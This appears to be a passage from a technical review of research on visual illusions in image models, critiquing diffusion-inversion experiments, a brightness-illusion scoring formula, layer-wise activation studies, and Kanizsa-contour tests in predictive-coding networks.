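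Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Stable Diffusion, which adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the picture rather than in its pixels. A pair of networks called an autoencoder compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers and later turns such a grid back into a picture. To see the result of inversion, the researchers decoded the grid and measured the targets in the resulting picture.

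The first illusion tested was simultaneous contrast. Over 3, 10 and 20 inversion steps, two equal grey squares came to differ in brightness, and the one on white became darker, as it does for people. The supplement to the conference version of *The Art of Deception* (2025) reports the same effect in DeepFloyd, a diffusion model that works on pixels, so the compression in Stable Diffusion can't be the only cause. In the supplement, DeepFloyd also shifts White's illusion, the Dungeon figure, the Chevreul figure and the luminance gradient as people do. If those results hold up, a simple pull towards the ground cannot be the whole explanation, since it would reverse the effect in the assimilation figures.

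The paper's explanation is that illusion figures lie outside the range of natural photographs, so the model cannot turn them into proper random noise, and the errors it makes on the way resemble human ones. The first figure gives this some support, since the compressed grid was still visibly different from random noise when the squares separated. But the paper also reports human-like shifts in ordinary greyscale photographs, the kind of picture these models learn from. Being unusual may make the shifts larger, but it does not seem necessary for them.

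### The scores on thousands of illusions

To go beyond single figures, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues used BRI3L, the dataset that Roy and colleagues built by varying the sizes and greys of five brightness illusions. It has 22,366 illusion images:

- 10,195 grid illusions
- 6,350 induced gratings, in which a uniform strip across a striped pattern seems to have stripes of its own
- 4,160 simultaneous contrast figures
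- 1,024 Hermann grids, in which grey smudges seem to appear where white bars cross on black
- 637 White's illusions

Each image has a mask marking the region people see as darker than it is. The score is the percentage of images in which a model's output darkens that region enough to meet a threshold, and a lower threshold requires more darkening.

| Method | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 1.0 |
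|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, 10 steps | 84.17 | 98.85 | 100.00 |
| Inversion, 5 steps | 44.02 | 91.43 | 99.88 |
| ODOG | 36.58 | 57.09 | 72.44 |
| CIWAM | 5.69 | 18.23 | 56.22 |
| Noise-removal network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 71.09 |
| Noise-and-blur network | not given | 0.00 | 74.95 |
| Autoencoder alone | 0.00 | 0.08 | 73.18 |

The autoencoder row gives the results when Stable Diffusion compresses a picture and decodes it again without any diffusion steps. The scores are near zero at the two stricter thresholds, so the darkening comes from the inversion steps.

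The table puts inversion far ahead of every other method, but some of the others were at a disadvantage. The filter models, ODOG and CIWAM, need settings that suit the picture. Because they had thousands of images to score, Gomez-Villa and colleagues used one published set of parameters for all of them, and both models might perform better with the best possible settings. The restoration networks were trained on small pictures and have narrow filters. In the earlier work, their greyscale illusion disappeared once the targets were a few pixels wider. BRI3L images are 256 pixels across, so many of the targets may be too large for these filters.

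Because 74% of the images are grid illusions or gratings, the total is also a poor measure of how well a method does on the rest. A method could fail on every White's illusion and lose less than three points.

The colour test used the colour questions from three sets made to test vision-language models, with hand-drawn masks. A picture counted as correct if the model's output matched the expected intensity in the regions the question mentions. Ten inversion steps gave scores of 90.4% on IllusionVQA, 96.7% on GVIL and 100% on HallusionBench. On the same sets, CIWAM scored 56.5%, 63.6% and 83.3%, and the two restoration networks each scored 14.2%, 21.3% and 33.3%.

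These sets are probably small. On IllusionVQA, the scores of 4.7% for the autoencoder, 14.2% for the restoration networks and 90.4% for inversion match 1, 3 and 19 correct answers out of 21. The HallusionBench scores could come from as few as six pictures. Even so, the gap between inversion and the restoration networks is large, and those networks may have scored low because they tend to shift colours towards the background.

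### What does the brightness score count?

The paper gives a formula for the BRI3L score, which it numbers as equation 8. It takes the average absolute difference between output and input inside the mask, and an image passes if

average of |output − input| < threshold × average input

This rule cannot have produced the table. Under it, a model that returned the picture unchanged would always pass, because its difference of 0 is below any positive threshold. The autoencoder returns pictures nearly unchanged, yet it scored 0.00% at the threshold of 0.8.

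The text beside the formula points to a different rule. It says that a lower threshold requires "greater darkness in the target regions". The natural version of that is

average output < threshold × average input

Under this rule, a threshold of 0.8 means that the region must become at least 20% darker, so an unchanged picture fails. The autoencoder's results fit this rule because its small reconstruction errors almost never darken a region by 10% but often darken it slightly, which is enough to pass at 1.0. Reversing the inequality in the printed formula would not fit the results, because an absolute difference ignores direction and nearly every reconstruction differs from its original. The supplement to the conference version does not correct the formula or explain the score further.

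If the score counts darkening, the last column of the table is close to worthless. The autoencoder gets 73% there without doing anything that anyone would call an illusion, and the restoration networks and ODOG do about as well. The threshold of 0.8 is closer to human experience. Roy and colleagues had seven people compare targets of grey value 150 with a standard patch. On average, the targets looked darker by the following amounts:

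| Illusion | Apparent loss in grey levels | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 54.76 | 37% |
| Simultaneous contrast | 43.08 | 29% |
| Grid | 37.42 | 25% |
| Induced grating | 34.50 | 23% |

All four averages exceed the 20% that the threshold of 0.8 requires, but a model can pass the threshold of 0.9 with an effect less than half as strong as the weakest of these averages. People could not make this comparison for the Hermann grid because its smudges have no physical counterpart. The score has no upper limit, so a model that turned a target black would pass at every threshold.

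A more serious worry is that the score can reward darkening that has nothing to do with the surround. The masks mark only the target that looks too dark, so the score doesn't include the identical target. A program that multiplied every pixel by 0.75 would score 100% in all three columns, although every pair of equal targets would stay equal. The earlier restoration studies avoided this problem by comparing the two targets in the same picture, which cancelled out any overall change.

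Inversion may well darken pictures in general. In a model that works on pixels, the factor √a_t shrinks every value towards mid-grey as the noise level rises. A target with a grey value of 200 out of 255 is 0.57 on the scale from −1 to +1. At a_t = 0.16, a high noise level, this factor alone would bring it to 0.23, or a grey value of about 157, which passes the 0.8 threshold. It also lightens targets darker than mid-grey, so it can't account for a score of 100% if some targets are that dark. BRI3L uses grey values of 100, 150, 200 and 250. The table comes from Stable Diffusion, where the factor acts on the compressed grid, so its effect on brightness after decoding is hard to predict. The rise from 44% at five steps to 84% at ten would fit either an illusion that grows with each step or a picture that gets steadily darker.

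The table would settle this if it also gave the same score for twin targets and matched controls. Some figures have a twin target, which people see as lighter. If inversion darkens both targets by the same amount, the score reflects no illusion. For BRI3L, Roy and colleagues made 1,149 control images that resemble the illusions but have little or no effect on people, such as grids with curved bars or added dots, but Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues report scores only for the illusions.

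Uniform darkening cannot explain the results for individual figures, because it would not make two equal squares differ. These results are therefore fairly good evidence that inversion can make equal targets differ in the same direction as they do for people. How often this happens across thousands of figures is still unknown, because the score does not distinguish this effect from general darkening.

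### Does noise erase the surround first?

Ranka and Chopra raise a different objection. They found signs of illusions in the activations of diffusion models but not in the finished pictures. To explain why inversion nonetheless shifts the pictures, they suggest that noise affects coarse and fine detail differently and destroys the surround faster than the target. The shifts would then be a side effect of how noise degrades pictures and would have little to do with how the model represents brightness.

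Some evidence makes this plausible. Gomez-Villa and colleagues acknowledge that inversion gradually destroys the layout of a picture, so they can no longer measure small targets. The supplement to *The Art of Deception* adds that inversion struggles with pictures full of fine detail. Many brightness illusions have finely detailed inducers, such as narrow stripes.

But losing the surround does not by itself make two equal targets differ. Random noise with an average of zero would leave their average values equal, however much of the surround it covered. In inversion, only the network's prediction can separate the targets, so the objection would have to claim that the network predicts different noise for them because their surroundings are breaking down, and that the resulting shift happens to go in the same direction as the one people see.

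The objection also fits White's illusion and gratings better than simultaneous contrast. In the first two, the inducers are narrow stripes, which could disappear early. In simultaneous contrast, the ground is a large uniform area and the target is a small square. Noise hides coarse structure last, so the ground should survive longer than the target. An appendix by Ranka and Chopra is consistent with this. At very high noise levels, broad gradients in the background leaked into small target regions and created false differences, some of which changed sign. They therefore based their main results on low noise levels. *The Art of Deception* counts inversion steps, and the counts alone don't show whether its results fall in that high-noise range.

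An experiment could test the objection by resetting the surround to its original values, scaled for the current noise level, after every inversion step. The network would then change only the target, and the surround could not disappear. If the targets still drifted apart as before, the breakdown of the surround would not be the cause. If they stayed equal, the objection would be right. Because the reset gives the network an unusual mixture of inputs, the experiment would also need a matched control with a uniform grey ground and the same reset.

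A figure that changes from one illusion into another would be a harder test for every account of these shifts. Howe devised a series that begins with White's illusion and widens the lines crossing the target from picture to picture until the figure becomes simultaneous contrast. The target that looked darker ends up looking lighter. Roy and colleagues trained a network on masks of the darker target and showed it this series, and the region it marked switched from one target to the other, as people's judgments do. Because that network learned from human labels, the result is not evidence about diffusion models. Inversion involves no such training. If inversion reversed which target was darker at about the same line width as it reverses for people, neither uniform darkening nor a fixed pull towards or away from the ground could explain it.

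## Where inside a diffusion model does an illusion leave a trace, and does it reach the picture?

Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured inversion in decoded pictures, so their results can't show which part of the network makes two equal targets differ. That requires reading the activations layer by layer, which Ranka and Chopra did for six diffusion models in July 2026. They then tried to transfer the difference from one picture to another.

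Five of the six models are U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks its input in stages to a small map, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it. Skip connections carry the activations of each shrinking stage straight to the enlarging stage of the same size, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. Three of these U-Nets work on pixels and were trained on photographs of churches, bedrooms or celebrities' faces. The other two, a second face model and Stable Diffusion 1.5, work on compressed pictures. The sixth model, DiT-XL/2, is a diffusion transformer, a chain of 28 self-attention blocks with no bottleneck or skip connections. For comparison, Ranka and Chopra ran four classifiers: ResNet-50, VGG-19 and the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16.

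### One pass through the network

The main test pictures were 35 colour illusions from GVIL, a set that Zhang, Pan and colleagues built to test vision-language models (*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, 2023). Each picture has two targets that have the same pixel values but look different to people. Most are contrast or assimilation figures. A few show colour constancy, as when a ship behind a blue filter still looks red. The matched control has the same two targets on a plain white background.

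For each picture, Ranka and Chopra mixed in noise at a chosen timestep, ran the network once and recorded the activations of every layer. At each position they reduced the channels to a single number, usually the largest activation in any channel. They then averaged these numbers over a box around each target and subtracted:

Δ = average over box A − average over box B

Their main results use timesteps 50 and 150 out of 1,000. With the usual noise schedule, a_t is about 0.97 at timestep 50, so the picture is still easy to make out.

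Activations in different layers have different scales, so the researchers converted the differences to Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

d = average of Δ across pictures / standard deviation of Δ across pictures

If Δ averages 2 and its standard deviation is 4, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.663 means box A has the higher activations in about 75% of pictures, compared with 50% by chance. So d measures how consistently the two boxes differ. But d can't show which target the network represents as lighter or redder, because a higher activation doesn't consistently correspond to a lighter or redder color.

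### A difference at the bottleneck

Ranka and Chopra concentrated on the church model. Before looking at the results, they picked three layers in or next to the bottleneck as the most likely places for an effect. The largest of the three effects was in the bottleneck's attention layer, with d = 0.663 at timestep 50 (95% interval 0.282 to 1.256) and 0.531 at timestep 150. Across the three layers, the difference between the boxes was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the illusions as for the matched controls.

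The d of 0.663 depends on taking the maximum across channels. At the same layer, the average, the overall magnitude (the square root of the summed squares) and the spread each gave a d between 0.356 and 0.388. The maximum gives a larger d partly because one channel, number 311, differs between the boxes far more consistently than the layer as a whole, with a d of 1.590.

The study tested for significance by swapping the labels A and B at random 10,000 times and counting how often chance alone produced as large an effect. For the bottleneck attention layer this gave p = 0.028, which doesn't fit the reported d of 0.663. With 35 pictures, the usual t statistic is d × √35, so a d of 0.663 gives t = 3.9 and a p of about 0.0004. The d for overall magnitude, 0.381, gives t = 2.25 and a p of about 0.03, close to the reported value. The p-values for the other two layers, 0.017 and 0.116, also fit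 the smaller effect sizes. It seems that the best-known effect size in the study and the p-value beside it come from different measures. Correcting for three layers would also lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0167, which none of the three passes, though 0.017 is very close.

Ranka and Chopra tested the church model's 41 layers at six timesteps, which makes 246 combinations. About 12 of these would pass an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 by chance. They found 28 that survived a correction for the number of tests, so chance is not a good explanation for the whole pattern. But the largest effect, d = 1.747, was at timestep 900, one of the high noise levels they exclude from their main claims because the background leaks into the boxes. Their strongest p-value, below 0.0001, is for this peak, not the bottleneck result.

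The statistics also treat the 35 pictures as independent, but the colour pictures in GVIL come from 11 originals, edited to make more versions, for example by moving the objects. The sample therefore has about three versions of each original. In the worst case, where all versions of an original give the same result, the effective sample is 11. A d of 0.663 would then be borderline (p about 0.05), and a d of 0.381 would be far from significant.

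### Perceived colour, or just different surroundings?

Even if the difference is real, it could have little to do with how the colours look, because the boxes contain background as well as the targets. An ellipse fills only about 79% of the rectangle around it. The researchers trimmed each box by 10%, which reduces the problem without removing it. The bottleneck makes the problem worse, because five halvings turn a picture 256 pixels wide into a map of 8 by 8 positions. Each position corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide and draws on pixels well beyond that, including the target's background.

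A control run by Ranka and Chopra shows how much the boxes can differ without any illusion. They filled pictures with random pixels and kept the boxes in the same places. At the bottleneck attention layer, d was −0.719 for these pictures and +0.381 for the illusions on the same measure. Since random pixels have no targets or inducers, the position and shape of the boxes must have produced the −0.719. Ranka and Chopra subtract this value from the one for the illusions and report an excess of 1.100, which assumes that the effect of position simply adds to the effect of the illusion. That may not hold in a nonlinear network, and pictures of random pixels are very unlike the illusions. The matched controls are a better baseline. The effect size for that comparison, again by overall magnitude, was 0.330, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.727 that just includes zero.

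Another control rotated each whole picture by 180 degrees and pasted the two boxes back in their original places. In a contrast figure with a black ground on the left and a white one on the right, this puts the left target on white, apart from the thin rim of black inside its box, and most people would probably see the contrast effect reverse. The activation difference hardly changed, from 3.24 for the original pictures to 3.49 for the rotated ones. We would expect this if the difference depends on the pixels in the box and not on how the target looks in its setting. But the test is weak. The interval for the change runs from −3.9 to +3.0, so it can't rule out that the distant surround produces most of the effect. Shuffling the pixels inside box A reduced the bottleneck effect from 0.663 to 0.206, so the arrangement inside the box clearly matters.

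None of this shows that the activations represent the illusion itself. To test that, we would need pictures on a uniform background in which one target really is redder. We could then measure how that real difference shifts the activations and check whether the illusion shifts them in the same direction.

Stable Diffusion would suit such a test because researchers know roughly how its compressed grid stores colour. According to *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), two of the grid's four channels carry mainly intensity and the other two carry hue. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reports that, in several image generators, changing a single channel moves the decoded colour in a consistent direction until the change is large enough to alter shapes as well. Both papers cover only the grid that enters the network, not its internal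 layers.

*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier comparison of Stable Diffusion's layers with people, though it did not use illusions. It used a large collection of human judgments about which of three photographed objects is the odd one out, and determined each layer's choice by comparing activations. The best layers agreed with people in 43 to 45% of cases. Guessing gives 33%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 67%. These layers were in the enlarging half of the network, not at the bottleneck. Red, green and yellow were easiest to read from shallower layers, while most other properties were easiest to read from the second enlarging block.

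Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, found that changing bottleneck activations alters the meaning of a generated picture in predictable ways, including in models trained on churches and bedrooms. If that holds for other diffusion models, the bottleneck is an odd place to look for perceived colour, and a difference between two boxes there may reflect what kind of thing the network infers in each place.

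### Does training to remove noise make the effect larger?

Ranka and Chopra also compared the largest effect in each network, ignoring its sign:

| Network | Trained to | Largest d |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, churches | remove noise | 0.663 |
| U-Net, bedrooms | remove noise | 0.573 |
| U-Net, faces | remove noise | 0.722 |
| U-Net, faces, compressed | remove noise | 0.982 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | remove noise | 0.656 |
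| DiT-XL/2 | remove noise | 0.711 |
| ResNet-50 | name objects | 0.485 |
| ViT-B/16 | name objects | 0.288 |
| VGG-19 | name objects | 0.269 |
| ViT-L/16 | name objects | 0.207 |

Every diffusion model has a d above 0.5, and every classifier has a d below 0.5. The researchers conclude that the training task matters more than the architecture, mainly by comparing DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, with ViT-B/16, a classifier, because both use self-attention. ViT-L/16 is larger than ViT-B/16 but has a lower d, which is evidence against size alone raising d.

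I don't think the table supports such a firm conclusion. The two transformers differ in more than their task. DiT-XL/2 receives a compressed picture and a class label, and its 28 blocks give it more chances of a large value than the other transformer's 12. With 35 pictures, the standard error of each d is about 0.18, so the gap of 0.42 is less than two standard errors of the difference if the two values are independent.

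Much of the gap between the transformers could come from their design rather than their training. Ranka and Chopra gave DiT-XL/2 random weights five times and measured each copy without training it. The largest effects in the five copies were 0.741, 0.422, 0.364, 0.130 and 0.098. One copy scored higher than the trained DiT-XL/2, and three scored higher than the trained ViT-B/16. Ranka and Chopra acknowledge that they can't fully separate architecture from training. An untrained copy of the church model also passed 0.5 at the bottleneck attention layer, and they advise against using that layer to tell trained networks from untrained ones, even though their main result comes from it.

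The gap also shrinks when the networks receive the same input. On clean pictures, the largest effect was 0.473 for the church model and 0.440 for ResNet-50. At timestep 50, the values were 0.464 and 0.374.

The attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others, give better evidence that training matters. In one layer of the church model's enlarging half, d was +0.952 after training and −0.305, −0.678 and −0.167 in three untrained copies. Training seems to have reversed the sign. But comparing trained and untrained models doesn't show whether a classifier would have learned the same thing. Testing that would require training one architecture as both a diffusion model and a classifier, from the same starting weights and with the same pictures.

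The location of the largest effect also differs between networks. Only the church model and Stable Diffusion have it at the bottleneck, and at Stable Diffusion's bottleneck the targets in 21 of 50 pictures were too small to cover a single position on the map. The largest effect is in the last enlarging stage in the bedroom model, in the first enlarging stage in both face models, and in the second-to-last block in DiT-XL/2. In the face model that works on pixels, the bottleneck effect is negligible.

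### Does the trace follow the strength of the illusion?

The link with perception would be closer if the difference grew with the strength of the illusion people see. People on the team that built GVIL checked which target looks lighter or redder, but nobody measured by how much. Ranka and Chopra therefore used FLODOG, a filter model of human brightness perception, in place of human measurements. They made greyscale figures and correlated FLODOG's predicted brightness with the church model's activations, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the two always rank positions in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The highest values were 0.78 for simultaneous contrast and 0.70 for the Hermann grid.

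Both values are the best of many layers and timesteps. They come from layers in the enlarging half, and the one for the Hermann grid is at timestep 700. A more basic concern is that FLODOG's output follows the actual light and dark areas of a picture fairly closely, and so do many activations. Comparing the activations with the plain pixel values, or a blurred copy of them, would test this. If those also correlate with the activations at 0.75, the agreement with FLODOG would not be evidence about illusions.

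On the colour pictures the average correlation was −0.019. The researchers suggest, speculatively, that the network may process brightness and colour separately. A simpler reading is that FLODOG ignores hue and so makes no useful prediction for most of these pictures, which means a correlation near zero is not evidence either way. The argument therefore has a gap, because the location and channel experiments used colour pictures, for which there is no measure of what people see, while the agreement with a model of human vision comes from greyscale pictures and other layers.

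They tested graded strength more directly with computer-drawn Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures at ten strengths, from 0 (no illusion) to 3. They measured differences with Glass's Δ, a relative of Cohen's d that divides by the spread of only one of the two sets of values. In one layer of the church model, Δ rose with the strength of the Ebbinghaus figure almost without exception (ρ = 0.976). For the Ponzo figure, the ordering was perfect in the layer just before the output, where Δ went from −0.77 at strength 0 to −1.56 at strength 3. Because a strength of 0 has no inducing effect, about half of the largest Ponzo difference was present without any illusion.

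Untrained networks responded to illusion strength almost as regularly, with |ρ| of about 0.95, but the sign varied from one set of random weights to the next. The program strengthens the illusion by changing the surroundings of the two targets more, so the activations will drift further apart in any network that mixes neighbouring pixels, and random weights determine which way. Ranka and Chopra reply that training adds the sign. That is fair, but a trained network always has some sign, and with no known link between that sign and "looks larger", the sign can't be right or wrong. Training several copies from different starting weights would at least show whether they always end up with the same sign.

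### Switching off channels

The researchers then tested whether the difference has any effect inside the network. At the bottleneck layer just before the attention layer, they set to zero the 140 of 512 channels with a d of at least 0.5 in either direction. This reduced the difference between the boxes in the attention layer by 43.8%. Setting 140 random channels to zero instead reduced it by 4.7% on average across 500 random sets, and only 0.8% of those sets reduced it as much as the selected channels did.

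They had selected and tested the channels on the same 35 pictures, which inflates the result. To correct for this, they selected the channels on 34 pictures, measured the effect on the one left out, and repeated this for every picture. The median reduction was 21.8%, and 32 of the 35 pictures showed a reduction. When they left out a fifth of the pictures at a time, the median was only 8.7%. These numbers may still be too high, because other versions of a left-out picture were usually also used for the selection. Leaving out all versions of an original at once would be a fairer test.

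So the channels do carry the difference forward by one layer, but it is less clear how much this tells us about illusions. The attention layer takes its input from the layer where the researchers removed the channels. Removing the channels that differ most between two boxes will usually make the next layer differ less between them, whatever the cause of the difference. Removing random channels controls for general damage but not for this effect. A stricter control would be to remove channels selected in the same way from pictures with no illusion, such as the random-pixel ones, where the boxes also differed.

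The details are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of the reduction came from removing the 84 channels more active at target B. Removing them should increase A's lead over B in that layer, but the lead shrank in the next layer. Removing the 56 channels more active at target A made little difference.

### The "perceptual phantom"

The most striking claim in the study is that the trace never reaches the picture. Ranka and Chopra patched activations from the illusion into the matched control while the model was processing the control, and looked at whether the two targets in the output came to differ in luminance. They expressed the result as a shift fraction:

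shift fraction = (Δ patched − Δ clean) / (Δ illusion − Δ control)

Here Δ is the difference in average pixel luminance between the two boxes. "Patched" and "clean" refer to the control picture as the model reconstructs it, with and without the patch. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it transferred everything. In the church model the value was 0.004 at the bottleneck attention layer. In the bedroom model, the compressed face model and DiT-XL/2 it lay between −0.0004 and 0.005. Every interval included zero, and a version with 20 denoising steps gave the same result. The researchers call such a representation a perceptual phantom, meaning a perceptual property that the network encodes and uses internally but that has disappeared by the time it produces a picture.

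The test would probably have missed an illusion that did reach the picture. To check the test, they patched in a change that should have been visible, raising the activations over the target by two standard deviations. The shift fraction was 0.002. They conclude that a single denoising step doesn't pass any patched difference on to the pixels. If so, the null result for the illusion doesn't tell us whether the illusion reaches the picture.

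The arithmetic of a single step explains part of this. At timestep 50, the clean estimate is

x_0 = (x_t − 0.17 × predicted noise) / 0.985

and x_t comes from the control picture, whatever anyone does to the activations. If a patch changes the predicted noise by 0.1 throughout a target, the estimate changes by about 0.018 on a scale from −1 to +1, or roughly two grey levels out of 255. At low noise, the picture is mostly a copy of the input, and the network only makes small corrections.

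The targets in an illusion have equal pixels, so Δ illusion and Δ control should both be 0, and so should the denominator of the shift fraction. The denominator is nonzero only because the boxes contain some background. A shift fraction of 1 would therefore mean that the patch had transferred the physical luminance of the background, which is not what people see in the target. Luminance is also the wrong thing to measure for many of these pictures. People see one target as red and the other as orange, and nine of the 35 pictures have almost no variation in luminance, so the shift fraction could miss a change in hue.

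In DiT-XL/2, a patch at the second-to-last block causes a large disturbance in the last one, which the researchers say self-attention and normalisation then absorb. In another test, they patched the last six blocks together and still found no change in the pixels. But this patch includes the output of the final block, so there are no later blocks to absorb the disturbance, only a last normalisation and a linear layer. A simpler explanation is that the predicted noise has little effect on the pixels.

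Ranka and Chopra also ran two tests that don't depend on patching between pictures. They switched off the 140 channels while the model reconstructed the illusion, and they amplified the same channels up to threefold. Neither consistently changed the difference between the targets. But switching off random channels had equally little effect, so most bottleneck channels may have little influence on that difference at low noise.

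The other argument concerns how much the whole picture changes. Switching off the 140 illusion-sensitive channels in the bottleneck attention layer changed the reconstruction 9 to 14% less than switching off random channels did. In the preceding layer, the change was 18 to 21% larger than with random channels. The study interprets this as a sign that the signal becomes "read-only" on its way to the output. In the attention layer, switching off the channels that are more active at target A changed the reconstruction 57 to 61% less than the random baseline, but this comparison may be unfair. This group has 56 channels in the preceding layer, and the study gives a single random baseline for groups of different sizes. If the baseline used 140 channels and the group also had about 56 channels in the attention layer, then switching off 60% fewer channels would be enough to explain a change about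 60% smaller.

We also know that the bottleneck can influence the picture. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes editing the meaning of pictures through the bottleneck's activations across all the denoising steps. A better check on the method could use one of these edits, which visibly changes a picture, as the positive control, and then patch the illusion in exactly the same way. If the edit showed up in the picture and the illusion didn't, the evidence for a phantom would be much stronger.

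### Should the picture show the illusion at all?

Even a perfect version of the experiment might find no illusion in the output, because a denoiser is trained to return the true pixel values, which has little to do with perception. The noisier the input, the more the output depends on what the denoiser has learned about natural pictures, which *Natural Image Statistics, Visual Representation, and Denoising* (Thobani, Leshchenko and Simoncelli, 2026) calls the "prior".

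A uniform grey target 30 pixels square has 900 pixels. At timestep 50, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.18 relative to the picture. Averaging the 900 pixels divides this by 30, leaving an error of 0.006, or less than one grey level. The network can recover the true grey from the target alone, and using the surround would only make the estimate worse. At a high noise level with a_t = 0.01, the noise is about ten times as strong as the picture, and the same average is off by about 0.33, or 42 grey levels. The surround is then informative, and a good denoiser should use it.

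At timesteps 50 and 150, a network that denoises well should discount the illusion, much as the 17-layer DnCNN barely changed the illusion figures. In the middle of the network, where context helps to work out what the picture shows, the activations over a target can depend on its surroundings even if the output is accurate. This would look exactly like a phantom, but that term implies that the network represents a false colour somewhere and then corrects it, and the experiments so far don't show a false colour.

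If an illusion reaches a denoiser's output, it should do so at higher noise. Ranka and Chopra left out those timesteps, which is a sensible precaution when studying activations. In the estimate of the clean picture, though, the background's influence on a target is the effect to look for. One could measure the two targets in that estimate at increasing noise levels, averaging over many noise samples and using a uniform background as the matched control.

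### Other studies of the layers

No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments. The overview of illusion research in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (October 2026) mentions no other study that looks for illusions in the individual layers of a diffusion model. The nearest comparison is with a masked autoencoder, a different kind of generative model that learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026), switching off attention heads weakened the contour that such a model drew, so what those heads compute does reach the picture. This may be because drawing the missing contour is part of that model's task, whereas shifting a colour does not help a diffusion model at low noise.

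Ranka and Chopra published their code and estimate that the whole project, including failed runs, took about 150 hours on one modest graphics processor, so a replication would need little compute. The greyscale illusions in BRI3L would be a better starting point than the 35 colour pictures, because BRI3L has thousands of illusions and includes control images.

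## Do image models fill in missing edges and see movement where there is none?

At low noise, a diffusion model's output is nearly a copy of its input, which leaves little room for an illusion. A masked autoencoder, by contrast, has to fill in the hidden parts of a picture, and a video predictor has to generate the next frame. If the added part contains an edge or a movement that the input lacks, researchers can measure it directly in the output.

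The standard figure for studying filled-in edges is the Kanizsa square, a version of the Kanizsa triangle. It consists of four discs, usually called pacmen, each with a quarter missing. When the discs are dark, people see a square slightly lighter than the page, with edges that cross the gaps between the discs.

A network can sort Kanizsa figures correctly without representing their missing edges. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (Pang, O'May and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which AlexNet, a convolutional classifier, learned to tell fat Kanizsa shapes from thin ones. People do this task using the gaps between the pacmen, but AlexNet used the direction each pacman faced.

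### Feedback and the Kanizsa square

Pang and colleagues therefore built a network that also outputs a picture. Three layers pass information upwards, as in a classifier, and three more pass predictions back down, the lowest of which predicts the picture itself. The design follows predictive coding, a theory in which higher areas of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones and use the errors to adjust. The network works on the same picture for many steps. At each step, a layer updates its activations like this:

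new = β × signal from below + λ × prediction from above + (1 − β − λ) × old − α × error gradient

With the usual settings (β = 0.2, λ = 0.1, α = 0.1), the old activations keep 70% of the weight. The last term changes a layer's activations so that they predict the layer below more accurately.

The network first learned to reconstruct photographs 32 pixels wide. Pang and colleagues then added a classifier and trained it to separate real squares from sets of four pacmen facing in random directions. They tested it on two arrangements it had never received. In the Kanizsa figure all the pacmen face inwards, and in the control they all face outwards.

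After the first upward pass, the network almost never classified either figure as a square. After 100 steps, the average probability of "square" was 0.478 for the Kanizsa figure and 0.201 for the control. Ordinary networks without feedback stayed at 0.003 or below for both. Feedback raised the probability for the control as well, so only part of the rise for the Kanizsa figure can be due to the illusion.

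Pang and colleagues measured the effect more directly in the reconstructed picture. At the middle of each side of the expected square, they compared two pixels just inside the side with two just outside, which have the same value in the input. They reversed the sign for light pacmen, which make the illusory square look darker, and averaged over the four sides. For the Kanizsa figure, the inside came out lighter by about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. That was 5 to 10 times the value for the outward and random pacmen, but a real square gives 0.3 to 0.6, so the illusory one was at most about 7% as strong. These values are averages over nine networks, which came from only three separate rounds of training on photographs.

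Setting λ to zero removed the illusion completely, whether Pang and colleagues did it after training or from the start of training. Setting α to zero made the brightness difference much larger. They conclude that feedback draws the activations towards what photographs usually contain, while the α term holds them to the actual input. The illusion also required training on photographs, since networks trained only on the simple shapes treated the inward and outward pacmen alike.

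Blur could produce much the same brightness pattern. In a Kanizsa figure with dark pacmen, the missing quarters all lie inside the square, so more dark area lies just outside each side than just inside it. Anything that smears the pacmen into the gaps will darken the outer strip more, which counts as a positive result. In the outward-facing control, the parts of the pacmen nearest the gap lie evenly on both sides of the line, so a smear should affect both strips about equally. The effect of α also fits this explanation, because that term makes the reconstruction more accurate. The networks trained only on shapes fit it less well, unless they drew the shapes more sharply. Blurring the input until it is as soft as the reconstruction, then taking the same measurement, would help test this explanation.

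Pang and colleagues also added feedback to VGG, a deeper classifier, without training it on any shapes. The inside of the Kanizsa square became lighter again, though the effect faded after some steps. The effect disappeared when they removed the feedback, but that is weak evidence in this case because they had already set α to zero, so the activations could not change without feedback.

### Shapes made of broken lines

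The pacman shapes in a Kanizsa figure have corners that match those of a real square. In an abutting grating, two sets of parallel lines meet, one shifted by half the distance between lines, and people see an edge along the boundary. *Abutting Grating Illusion* (Fan and Zeng, 2022) turns this into a recognition test by filling an object's silhouette with one set of lines and the background with the other.

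They tested 109 pretrained networks on 160 silhouettes from 16 categories, with four line directions and six spacings. In every combination, most networks scored near chance (6.25%). Only five scored above 20% in any combination. Three of these were trained with DeepAugment, which adds heavily distorted copies of photographs to the training set. Another, the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt, named about 71% of the plain silhouettes, close to the human average of 75%, but lost far more accuracy on the gratings than the DeepAugment networks did. People also struggle when the lines are far apart, so failure at wide spacings doesn't by itself show that the networks differ from people.

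Fan and Zeng found filters in the first layer of a DeepAugment network that respond to the ends of lines, as some cells in the visual cortex do. After the next pooling step, the responses joined into a continuous line along the object's outline. Pooling had a similar effect in all five networks they examined, including one with random weights, so a continuous response along an illusory edge can appear even in a network that cannot use it to recognise anything.

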